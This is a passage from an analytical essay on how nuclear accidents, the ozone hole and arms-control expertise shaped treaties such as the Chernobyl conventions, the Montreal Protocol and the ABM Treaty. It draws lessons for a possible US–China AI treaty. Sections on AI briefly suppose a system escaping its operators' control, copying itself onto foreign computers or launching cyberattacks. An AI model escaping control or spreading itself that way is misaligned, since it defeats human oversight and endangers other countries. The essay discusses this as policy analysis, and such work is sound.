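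The agency's voluntary inspections, begun in 1982 after Three Mile Island, show how quickly interest faded. Blix said in September 1986 that there would be 20 a year by 1988, but the agency carried out only 11 in 1989 and between five and seven a year from 1990 to 1995.

Some countries restricted nuclear power on their own. Italy gave up its four plants, and Germany, Spain and Switzerland stopped ordering new ones. France carried on much as before, and Russia and Ukraine kept building after the Soviet Union broke up, though more slowly. In 1989 companies that ran nuclear plants held the first meeting of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in Moscow. They modelled its reviews of members' plants on INPO's, extending to other countries a system that American companies had set up after Three Mile Island.

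Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Serious work on it began after a conference in 1991, when the Soviet bloc had collapsed and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors were examining old Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe. Most accounts trace the treaty to Chernobyl, which did make reactor safety an international subject, but the old reactors were probably a more immediate reason to act.

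The 1994 treaty requires states to have a regulator, safety laws and emergency plans, but it sets no penalties. Its drafters left out the IAEA's detailed technical standards, partly because engineers would keep revising them. Every three years each member government, including Japan's, reports on its own plants, and the others question it. The IAEA's lawyers wrote in 2006 that early doubts about these reviews had proved unfounded, and that the April 2005 meeting had found every country present in compliance.

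### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down. The accident received the top rating, 7, on the international scale of nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. But most of the fallout that left Japan came down in the Pacific, and other countries suffered little measurable harm from it.

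The year before, Japan had told the other members of the safety convention that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. Hibbs (2015) concludes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Japan had apparently not met the treaty's requirements to site plants safely and keep the regulator independent. The other members could not force it to comply.

Advocates of stronger rules therefore had a severe accident, an obvious fault in an existing treaty and a remedy. Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory, and the agency put forward similar ideas. The United States, China and India rejected them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Governments adopted a non-binding Action Plan instead. Its section on international law focused mainly on carrying out existing treaties, according to Andrea Gioia, a lawyer at the IAEA.

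Switzerland tried again in December 2013, with an amendment that would have set safety targets for old reactors as well as new ones. Hibbs writes that many countries had no objection in principle to targets for new reactors. Countries with older reactors, above all the United States, objected that upgrading them would cost too much or be impossible, so the plants would have to close. Firms that sold reactors also lobbied their governments, each worried that the targets might favour a competitor's design. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference dropped the amendment and issued a non-binding statement.

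### Was it the shock?

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | None | Fallout over much of Europe, large losses of food | Very little |
| Rules already in place | No guidelines on reporting or help; an abandoned draft on help | Non-binding guidelines on both | Binding treaties on reporting, help and safety |
| Main proposal | Treaties on reporting and help | Treaties on reporting and help | Compulsory safety standards |
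| Cost to states with reactors | Low | Low | High |
| What governments adopted | Guidelines | Two binding treaties | A non-binding plan |

Chernobyl is better evidence than the Cuban missile crisis that sudden shocks lead states to take a risk seriously. Kennedy and Khrushchev were already close to a partial test ban before the missile crisis, whereas the IAEA's board had turned down binding treaties on accidents before Chernobyl and ordered them less than four weeks after it. Delegates cited the accident and the public's reaction to it as their reasons. The Italian expert said his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. The American said the world's public "urgently wished" to see the treaties approved.

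The order of events also counts against the idea that experts had gradually persuaded governments. Soviet specialists gave their full account of the accident at a meeting in late August, after the drafting had finished, so governments agreed on what to do before their experts had agreed on the cause. The experts' guidelines alone had not led anyone to accept an obligation, but they gave the drafters a starting point, and without them five months might not have been enough.

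Three Mile Island had neither foreign victims nor finished guidelines, so comparing it with Chernobyl cannot establish which of the two led to treaties in 1986. The harm abroad seems more important, since it gave other governments a direct stake in how the Soviet Union behaved. Fukushima had a better legal starting point than Chernobyl and the same severity rating, but it produced no treaty. That could be because it hurt few people outside Japan. But the American objection was about the cost of old plants, which did not depend on how far the fallout travelled. The United States had asked for a treaty on emergency help after Three Mile Island.

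On the scale of outcomes, the two conventions of 1986 are a 4, like the test ban, and the Action Plan is at most a 3. The test ban at least made the superpowers stop something they had been doing. Under the conventions, governments only had to report accidents and consider requests for help, and most of them wanted to reassure the public so that nuclear power could continue. Chernobyl shows that a shock can get a stalled proposal adopted very quickly when the proposal requires little of almost all states, but it is poor evidence that a shock will make states give up something they value.

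### An AI treaty on the same model

An AI treaty between the United States and China as narrow as the 1986 conventions would require each government to report at once if an AI system from its country escaped its operators' control and began copying itself onto computers abroad. That government would then have to share what it knew about the cause and how to contain the system. The same would apply if a runaway system launched a cyberattack that threatened another country's power grid. Either government could ask the other for help, and the other could decline. Both would need officials on call to receive warnings, and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 might provide them.

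Such a treaty would not restrict what anyone trained or released, or require tests beforehand. It would not cover a system that tried to escape and failed, or one that showed a dangerous ability inside a laboratory, since neither would have effects across a border. Yet other developers could learn most from those cases. Reporting on military AI would probably be optional, as it is for nuclear weapons. Even for civilian systems, a government might withhold details on security grounds. France said in 1986 that the reporting convention implicitly allowed this.

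An AI incident would also be easier to keep secret. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for more than two days, because Swedish instruments detected the radiation and wind patterns helped to locate its source. An AI incident may leave nothing that a neighbouring country can measure, and the victims of an attack may not know that an AI system carried it out. The government might not know about the incident unless its laws required companies to report it.

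A duty to warn also helps only if there is time to act. Fallout took days to cross Europe, long enough for a government that was warned promptly to keep cows off contaminated grass. Software can reach another country in seconds, so a warning sent after an AI system had escaped might come too late to stop it from spreading.

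## The ozone layer and the climate: expert agreement with and without a strong treaty

Governments gave up almost nothing they valued under the Chernobyl conventions. But in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable group of chemicals used in products from refrigerators to spray cans. Three years later they agreed to stop making them. Some people credit the shock of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which scientists had announced in 1985. Others credit gradual shared belief, because scientists had by then been warning about CFCs for eleven years. Climate change is a useful comparison because experts have agreed about it for decades, yet governments have accepted only weak limits on emissions.

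### Eleven years of warnings

CFCs are not flammable or poisonous, which made them ideal for refrigerators and later for air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning circuit boards. But nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs slowly rise into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would mean more cases. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

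Even so, Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned all but essential ones. Canada, Sweden and Norway did much the same. Spray cans were easy to give up, and other uses of CFCs continued to grow.

Estimates of the danger then fell. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would destroy 15 to 18 per cent of the ozone layer over a century, but by 1983 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent, as the science-policy scholar Roger Pielke recounts in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*. Some American delegates to the international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols had they known this earlier. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries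 to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing, but the European Community refused.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The paper on the ozone hole came out that May.

| Date | Event | What scientists knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | A theory, with no measured loss of ozone |
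| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC aerosols | The academy expects a loss of 15 to 18 per cent over a century |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, without limits | The academy's estimate has fallen to 2 to 4 per cent |
| May 1985 | British scientists publish the Antarctic hole | Ozone there has dropped by about 40 per cent each spring, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, halving CFC use | Scientists still dispute the cause of the hole |
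| March 1988 | An international panel reports | CFCs caused the hole, and ozone is thinning over the northern hemisphere too |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end production by 2000 | The cause is settled |

Pielke concludes from this history that governments acted well before scientists agreed. He is right about the aerosol bans. The Vienna Convention is weaker evidence. It is a 4 on the scale of outcomes because it was a binding treaty, but it imposed no restrictions, so a government could sign it without believing that CFCs did any harm.

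### What the hole changed

The British scientists who found the ozone hole had hesitated to publish because their readings seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites should have detected it earlier, but their computers were programmed to discard measurements that far below what the models predicted.

People call the hole a shock because it was sudden, huge and easy to picture. In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the chemical company DuPont, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". The following spring, American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs. One of their lawyers said that delay could bring an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

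Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, remembered the talks differently. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) said that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit their models of ozone loss and might have had a natural cause. The argument for limiting CFCs rested instead on those models, which predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes had found no significant loss either. Even the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), when it proposed rules to carry out the treaty, worked on the assumption that CFCs had not caused the hole. Benedick therefore described the protocol as preventive action rather than a response to harmful events.

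Both accounts can be true. Negotiators could leave the hole out of their arguments while public alarm about it kept their governments negotiating. Benedick also had a reason to play down the hole's influence. He had told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, and a treaty based on careful science reflects better on its negotiator than one based on a scare.

But the hole cannot have been enough. The European Community resisted deep cuts for two years after the discovery, and governments took 28 months to agree on a protocol, compared with five months for the Chernobyl conventions. They moved faster once scientists had explained the hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group led by NASA, showed that CFCs were responsible and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Within a week DuPont, the world's largest producer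 of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

The panel's report was both an expert finding and a shock, a combination that Haas's theory allows. It meant that the models behind the Montreal Protocol had underestimated ozone loss, and that the countries that made the chemicals were losing ozone above their own people.

### Haas's evidence

Haas made ozone one of his test cases for the theory of epistemic communities. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews he carried out between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya, and on files from the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). He argues that a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials informed governments and CFC manufacturers, helped them draw up policies, and in some cases took over decision-making channels. Its greatest success was winning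 over the United States and DuPont, and this changed the choices open to everyone else.

Good evidence supports this. In 1984 NASA and several other bodies organised a review by about 150 scientists from various countries, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick thought governments that disagreed so widely could not have reached a political solution without an accepted body of data. At DuPont, a specialist changed what the company believed about the danger, as Haas's theory predicts. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist there, worked with a colleague in 1986 to model the effects of rising CFC production. They found significant ozone losses under almost every assumption, and the company publicly supported international limits that September. McFarland later served as the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and within days of its report he recommended that DuPont all but stop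 making CFCs.

The weak point is who counts as a member of the community. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Benedick and his superior John Negroponte alongside Molina and Rowland. If the officials who ran American ozone policy belonged to the community, then its influence on American policy is partly true by definition. Better evidence would come from officials outside the community who began as sceptics and changed their minds. Some of President Reagan's economists did, though a cost-benefit calculation persuaded them.

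### Who stood to gain

The Council of Economic Advisers was at first doubtful about regulating CFCs. But in a May 1987 memo to the White House, published by the National Security Archive (2024), it estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths in the United States, and that the benefits would exceed the costs by about 100 to 1. A further 30 per cent cut also looked worthwhile to the council.

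The memo arrived while Reagan's cabinet was fighting over the treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies wanted to drop the further 30 per cent and questioned the science. According to Benedick, opponents of the treaty suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to keep the strong American position. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him, but the memo had given him a good reason to accept some regulation despite his dislike of it.

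Sunstein bases his whole explanation on calculations of this kind. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If only the United States had made the cuts, it would still have gained $1,373 billion at the same cost. But acting alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 with no controls anywhere, 49 per cent with American cuts alone, and about 1 per cent with the treaty. The United States therefore had reason to act whatever others did, and an even better reason to get them to join.

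These estimates cannot explain why the United States first took a strong position, because its negotiators were already calling for a 95 per cent cut in February 1987, three months before the council's memo. They do help explain why it didn't retreat. The estimates also depended on the scientists, since an economist can count the cancers a treaty would prevent only after accepting that CFCs destroy ozone. Sunstein's explanation therefore conflicts less with Haas's than it first appears.

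Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international limits on CFCs because only governments could create a market for substitutes, and because it feared stricter American rules if the talks failed. Pielke notes that the company had identified a replacement for its main CFCs by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980. But substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal, and DuPont stopped funding research on them. The aerosol ban had also left American CFC factories with too much capacity and low profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Pielke adds that DuPont's CFC patents were expiring, though company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this had not influenced them.

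Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries and its counterparts in France and Germany still sold CFCs for aerosols, and they worried that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. They were also very close to their governments. Benedick's team once came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Britain helped lead the resistance even though its own scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Benedick said that Britain stopped funding their Antarctic mission for political reasons. American chemical companies paid for the work instead.

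Poorer countries had little to gain. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," an Indian diplomat told Benedick. The protocol gave them ten extra years before they had to cut, and in 1990 the richer countries set up a fund to help them pay for the change. The protocol also provided for trade penalties against countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

Experts made the danger believable and supplied the numbers, while the prospect of new profits and a very low cost made acting attractive. The ozone hole probably sped up action, but that is harder to establish. The world was less prepared in 1985 than The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, suggests. It describes the hole as a warning shot that worked because institutions, solutions and political support were almost all in place when it came. But DuPont had shelved its substitutes and did not yet support limits on CFCs,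 and the only treaty set no limits. Companies and governments did much of the preparation in the two years after the discovery, so a shock may still be useful when the remedy isn't ready, provided that people stay worried long enough to finish it.

### Thirty-eight years of agreement about the climate

Benedick also helped organise the expert consensus on climate. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science. Until then, a small, mostly self-selected group of scientists had been doing this. Some officials who generally opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they thought it would give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups disliked it for the same reason. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988. Governments approve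 its summaries line by line, so almost all of them have endorsed its findings.

The first climate treaty, the Framework Convention of 1992, was much like the first ozone treaty. Governments agreed to gather information and to aim at preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but the United States insisted on leaving out numerical limits. Negotiators had added limits to the ozone treaty within three years, but took five to add them to the climate treaty. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only the richer countries, so China had no obligation to cut emissions. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Sunstein observed ten years later that many of the countries that had ratified it were exceeding its limits. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets.

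Those targets are far too low. According to UNEP's October 2026 report (summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026), global emissions must fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to keep peak warming below about 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. If countries fully kept their latest pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent. Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted one, and the United States had left the agreement in January.

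A month later, the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall decision. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) reports that a few countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while a larger group refused to accept a text without one. Because the conference works by consensus, either group could block a decision. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the European Union for threatening to walk out. On either account, agreement about the cause of warming did not help the delegates agree on a response.

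### Why belief was not enough

Cutting greenhouse gases costs far more than replacing CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and most of heavy industry. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, thought Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities a climate agreement must deal with and how much deeper the changes must go.

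The benefits also go mostly to people in other countries. Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10, and each country's cut is worth 6 to each of them. If both cut, each receives 12 and pays 10, so each is better off by 2. But a country that cuts alone pays 10 for a benefit of 6, while its neighbour gets 6 without paying. Each country is therefore better off by 4 if it doesn't cut, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it would exist even if both governments fully accepted the IPCC's reports. With about 190 countries instead of two, each one's share of the benefit from its own cuts is usually much smaller. Ozone was different for the United States, because its own cuts were worth about 65 times what it would pay for them.

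Sunstein goes further, noting that influential studies at the time suggested the United States would lose from the Kyoto Protocol even if every party complied, so the treaty did not solve the dilemma for Washington. He acknowledges that other economists thought such studies understated the damage from warming. But Democratic and Republican officials accepted the studies, and their view was what mattered to American policy.

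Climate policy's losers are also easier to identify than its winners. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that it would concentrate its costs on particular industries and spread its benefits thinly. With ozone it was nearly the reverse, since a handful of chemical companies stood to profit and their customers shared the cost. A coal company has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes to sell. This may also explain why falling costs have not ended opposition to climate policy. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, but the United States still left the Paris Agreement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* had objected to Sunstein that a country's total costs and benefits do not always drive its policy, and that objection has held up well.

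Someone who believes in the shock route could reply that the climate has never had a shock like the discovery of the ozone hole. Warming is gradual, and people are used to bad weather. Benedick thought that some environmental groups had exaggerated after the hot American summer of 1988, and that the public lost interest when disaster did not follow. Climate differs from ozone in having had no single great shock and in having no cheap remedy, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much each difference matters.

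Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later pressed for limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. Both had access to the same science throughout. The costs each country expected seem to explain this reversal much better than expert belief or public fear. Shared belief still achieved something on climate, since UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but it has worked slowly and mostly where the alternatives have become cheap.

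### Which of these problems AI has

AI looks more like the climate than like ozone in how much governments and companies would lose from limits. Governments want advanced AI for their economies and armed forces, and nobody is offering a harmless substitute. The companies that would lose most are few, rich and well connected. One of them might still gain, as DuPont did, if it could meet strict safety rules more easily than its competitors. But if an American company supported a treaty for that reason, Chinese officials would probably suspect it of seeking an advantage, just as European officials suspected DuPont.

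Countries also have an incentive to let others act on AI, and in one way the problem is worse. A country that stops developing AI may fear losing a war, a much greater loss than the exports it risked by giving up CFCs early. But very few countries can build the most advanced systems, so two governments could settle much of the issue between themselves, whereas climate negotiators need almost every country.

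The biggest difference is that, with AI, the incentives depend on what officials believe. If American officials were convinced that a system would escape its operators' control, they would, as with ozone, have good reason not to build it even if China did nothing in return, because the damage might well start at home. If they thought the chance was small, or that China would build the system anyway and the United States would suffer either way, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. So persuading officials could achieve more with AI than it has with the climate, where most governments accept the danger and still find it cheaper to wait.

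AI experts would have to agree first, and they disagree more about loss of control than climate scientists do about warming, even though governments now have an International AI Safety Report to consult. Ozone scientists at least had something to measure, but chlorine over Antarctica had risen to more than three times its natural level before anyone could see an effect on the ozone, which then collapsed within a few years. People waiting for an AI incident to settle the argument are assuming that the danger will become visible earlier than the ozone damage did.

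## Scientists, officials and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Experts who advised governments on avoiding nuclear war had even less to measure than the ozone scientists did, because nobody had ever fought one against an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. They relied on theory, including the idea that a country could make itself less safe by building defences against missiles. The American defence secretary made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, and Kosygin rejected it. Yet on 26 May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each gave up the right to defend its whole territory against missiles. No accident or near-war came just before it. The treaty is the best place to look for evidence of whether military rivals can come to share a belief and act on it.

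### Why a shield could be dangerous

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one builds a defence that it hopes will stop half of an attack. The other wants to be sure it can still retaliate as heavily as before, so it doubles its force to 2,000. If the defence works as hoped, 1,000 missiles get through, as many as with no defence, and both countries have spent a great deal of money. If it stops only a fifth of the 2,000, 1,600 get through, and the country that built it is worse off than before.

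This works only if adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. Many American weapons scientists thought it was, because an attacker could use decoys or fit several warheads to one missile (MIRVs), and the defender would need interceptors for every decoy and warhead.

Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first might destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, and defences too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few that remained. Each side would then have reason to strike first and to fear that the other would.

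Most senior American officers found this way of thinking odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Emanuel Adler quotes in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). The reasoning seemed to imply that the United States should leave its cities undefended even if it learned how to defend them.

### How the idea reached Moscow

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped run a government study in 1957 that convinced him no defence could protect Americans in a global nuclear war if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. Around 1960 he belonged to a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control. Its other members included the economist Thomas Schelling, the biochemist Paul Doty and Henry Kissinger, who then taught at Harvard, according to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the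 Cold War* (2023). The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control that autumn, and the book version sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. President Kennedy then made Wiesner his science adviser, and several others from the seminar took government posts.

So far this is the process Haas describes, in which specialists gain office and take their theory with them. Adler adds that these specialists were a loose coalition. Some of the scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control as a stopgap, but they were all opposed to people who thought a nuclear war could be won. This might reassure AI researchers who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, since they could still agree on one limit.

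The Soviet Union, by contrast, was pursuing missile defence. Khrushchev had boasted that his missiles could hit a fly in outer space, and in November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like an interceptor. American scientists had begun arguing against such systems that January at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, where Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. According to *Arms Control Physics*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts in talks that year that a determined enemy would defeat any ABM system and that building one would start an arms race, and they proposed a treaty. Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences,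 later helped persuade their government.

Pugwash was too large and public for detailed work. *Communicators in the Cold War*, a history of these contacts, concludes that the scientists needed a smaller group for their expertise to affect politics. From 1963 Doty chaired the American side of a separate Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran with Ford Foundation money. The Americans at its Moscow meeting in December 1967 included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Franklin Long, a chemist then on the president's science advisory committee. People like these could report what each government was thinking without committing either one to anything.

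Evangelista thinks Soviet scientists had an advantage over American scientists in influencing their own government. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with everyone else who wanted the government's attention. It could therefore be harder for an outside idea to enter a dictatorship, but the dictatorship could act on it more quickly if it reached the right few people.

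### Glassboro

By the end of 1966 American commanders wanted a missile defence of their own. On 4 January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met them and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The guest list in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* also includes all four men who had served as presidential science adviser since Sputnik. The physicist Herbert York, who also attended, later recalled that none of the scientists thought a defence against a Soviet attack would work. Johnson put off full deployment and asked Moscow for talks.

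Kosygin was not receptive. When he visited London that February, the British foreign secretary told him that building ABM systems would cause concern, according to a British record in the National Security Archive. Kosygin told reporters during the visit that a system for preventing attack could hardly be a cause of the arms race.

Kosygin met Johnson in June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls this the first time the United States put the case for limiting missile defences to Soviet leaders. Johnson had brought McNamara to explain it, and over lunch on 23 June McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary by the State Department official Benjamin Read, shows that this went badly. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension.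 He had read a speech in which McNamara pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, a comparison on which the whole theory rested, and had concluded that the Americans took a "commercial approach" to the problem. That afternoon he said the speech still shocked him.

Two days later Johnson asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin replied that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the war in Vietnam went on.

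McNamara had not won the argument in Washington either. In a September speech he explained why a race in missile defences would leave nobody safer, but also announced that the United States would build a light system called Sentinel. He justified it as protection against the small missile force he expected China to acquire.

A month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American offer to limit missile defences. He also asked for permission to publish an article on the subject, but the leadership refused.

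### The two governments change places

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union agreed to talks on offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson planned a summit to open them, but called it off after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. Negotiators first met in Helsinki in November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president and Kissinger was his national security adviser.

By then the Soviet delegation was expressing a different view of missile defence. William Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, traces the negotiations through declassified American documents. In January 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilising, which was much the same argument that Kosygin had rejected at Glassboro.

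The American position had also changed, moving away from McNamara's. Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites, some of which would protect American missiles. He and Kissinger wanted it partly for its own sake and partly to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought a president who feared heavy retaliation might be less resolute in a crisis. Schelling and Wiesner thought this fear kept the peace. Kissinger had sat in the same seminar and understood the mechanism, but he wanted American presidents to fear retaliation less.

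In April 1970 the Americans offered a treaty that would let each country defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may well have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get money from Congress for Safeguard, a larger system. Instead, the Soviet delegation showed interest. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, worried that senators would hear about it and stop funding Safeguard.

When the wider negotiations stalled that winter, the Soviets pressed to deal with ABM systems first, although Kosygin had refused in 1967 to discuss them separately from offensive weapons. The Soviets also proposed that the treaty expressly ban national missile defences, and the Americans readily agreed.

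The final treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field. An amendment in 1974 cut this to one site. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side could check on the other by satellite, since the radars that a national defence needs are huge and take years to build. The treaty scores 5 on the scale of outcomes, and unlike the Chernobyl conventions, it barred something that both militaries had wanted. Its preamble, which Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012) reprints, calls limits on missile defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race" in offensive arms, a point American scientists had been making to Soviet scientists since 1964.

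### Other reasons for signing

The simplest rival explanation, that the defences didn't work, could explain why the Soviet Union cut back its own defences but not why it wanted the Americans to stop as well. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviet Union had greatly scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it saw that a large enough attack would overwhelm the system. But a government that thought all such systems useless would be happy to watch its rival waste money on them. Soviet leaders must therefore have feared either that American defences would one day work or that they would set off an arms race.

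Fear of American technology could explain much of the Soviet Union's support for the treaty. Adler acknowledges in a note that Soviet leaders saw the United States as well ahead, and that they also wanted better relations, money for the civilian economy and a treaty that recognised them as equals. Any of these could have led them to support the treaty without Pugwash's influence.

The Soviet wish to be recognised as an equal explains the timing especially well. In 1967 the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. Limits on defences alone would have preserved that lead, so Kosygin had good reason to resist them whatever he thought of McNamara's theory. By 1970 the two sides had about the same number of missiles, but a treaty on almost any strategic weapon would have recognised that equality. Parity doesn't explain why the Soviet side wanted to begin with defences,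 or why it proposed banning national defences outright.

In the United States, Congress may have mattered more than any theory. In August 1969 the Senate tied over funding for Safeguard, and the plan survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Burr concludes that support in Congress was too weak for Nixon to get even the thin national defence he wanted, and that by mid-1971 a strict limit was hard to avoid. Senators worried about the arms race, the influence of defence contractors and whether the system would work. People in several cities had also objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs.

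Scientists also testified publicly against the system. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured it, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who usually spoke out on defence were against it. By 1969 the American opponents of ABM systems had lost much of their influence in the White House, and they had more success persuading senators to withhold funding. In Haas's account, by contrast, experts mostly work from inside ministries.

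The best evidence for the Soviet side comes from Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* draws on Russian archives and interviews. He concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In the Academy of Sciences archive he found a draft memo from September 1972, among Millionshchikov's papers, on the results of 15 years of Pugwash. It credits Pugwash proposals with helping to produce the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, including the 1963 test ban. The list looks generous, since it includes so many of the decade's arms agreements and Millionshchikov was reporting to his own academy on work he had helped to lead, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. The memo does show that a senior Soviet insider thought his colleagues would accept this claim.

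A later letter is more persuasive. In 1983 a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists about President Reagan's new plans for missile defence. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, a Physics Today article by the federation's chairman at the time, reports that they recalled how American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet ones in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and would only stimulate an arms race. They asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The Soviet scientists wanted allies against Reagan's programme, so they had a motive for flattery, but it was still a large concession to say that the other side's physicists had taught their own how to think about a weapon.

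Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Soviet military writers were already discussing changes in doctrine in 1964 and 1965, during the Pugwash talks, so some of them may have reached similar conclusions independently. Soviet officials probably knew this particular argument because of the scientists, and parity, cost and American technology then gave them reasons to use it. Nobody can say whether those reasons would have been enough on their own.

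### New tactics or new aims

The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, offers a way to judge how deep the change went. He distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which officials see that their aims conflict and change their priorities.

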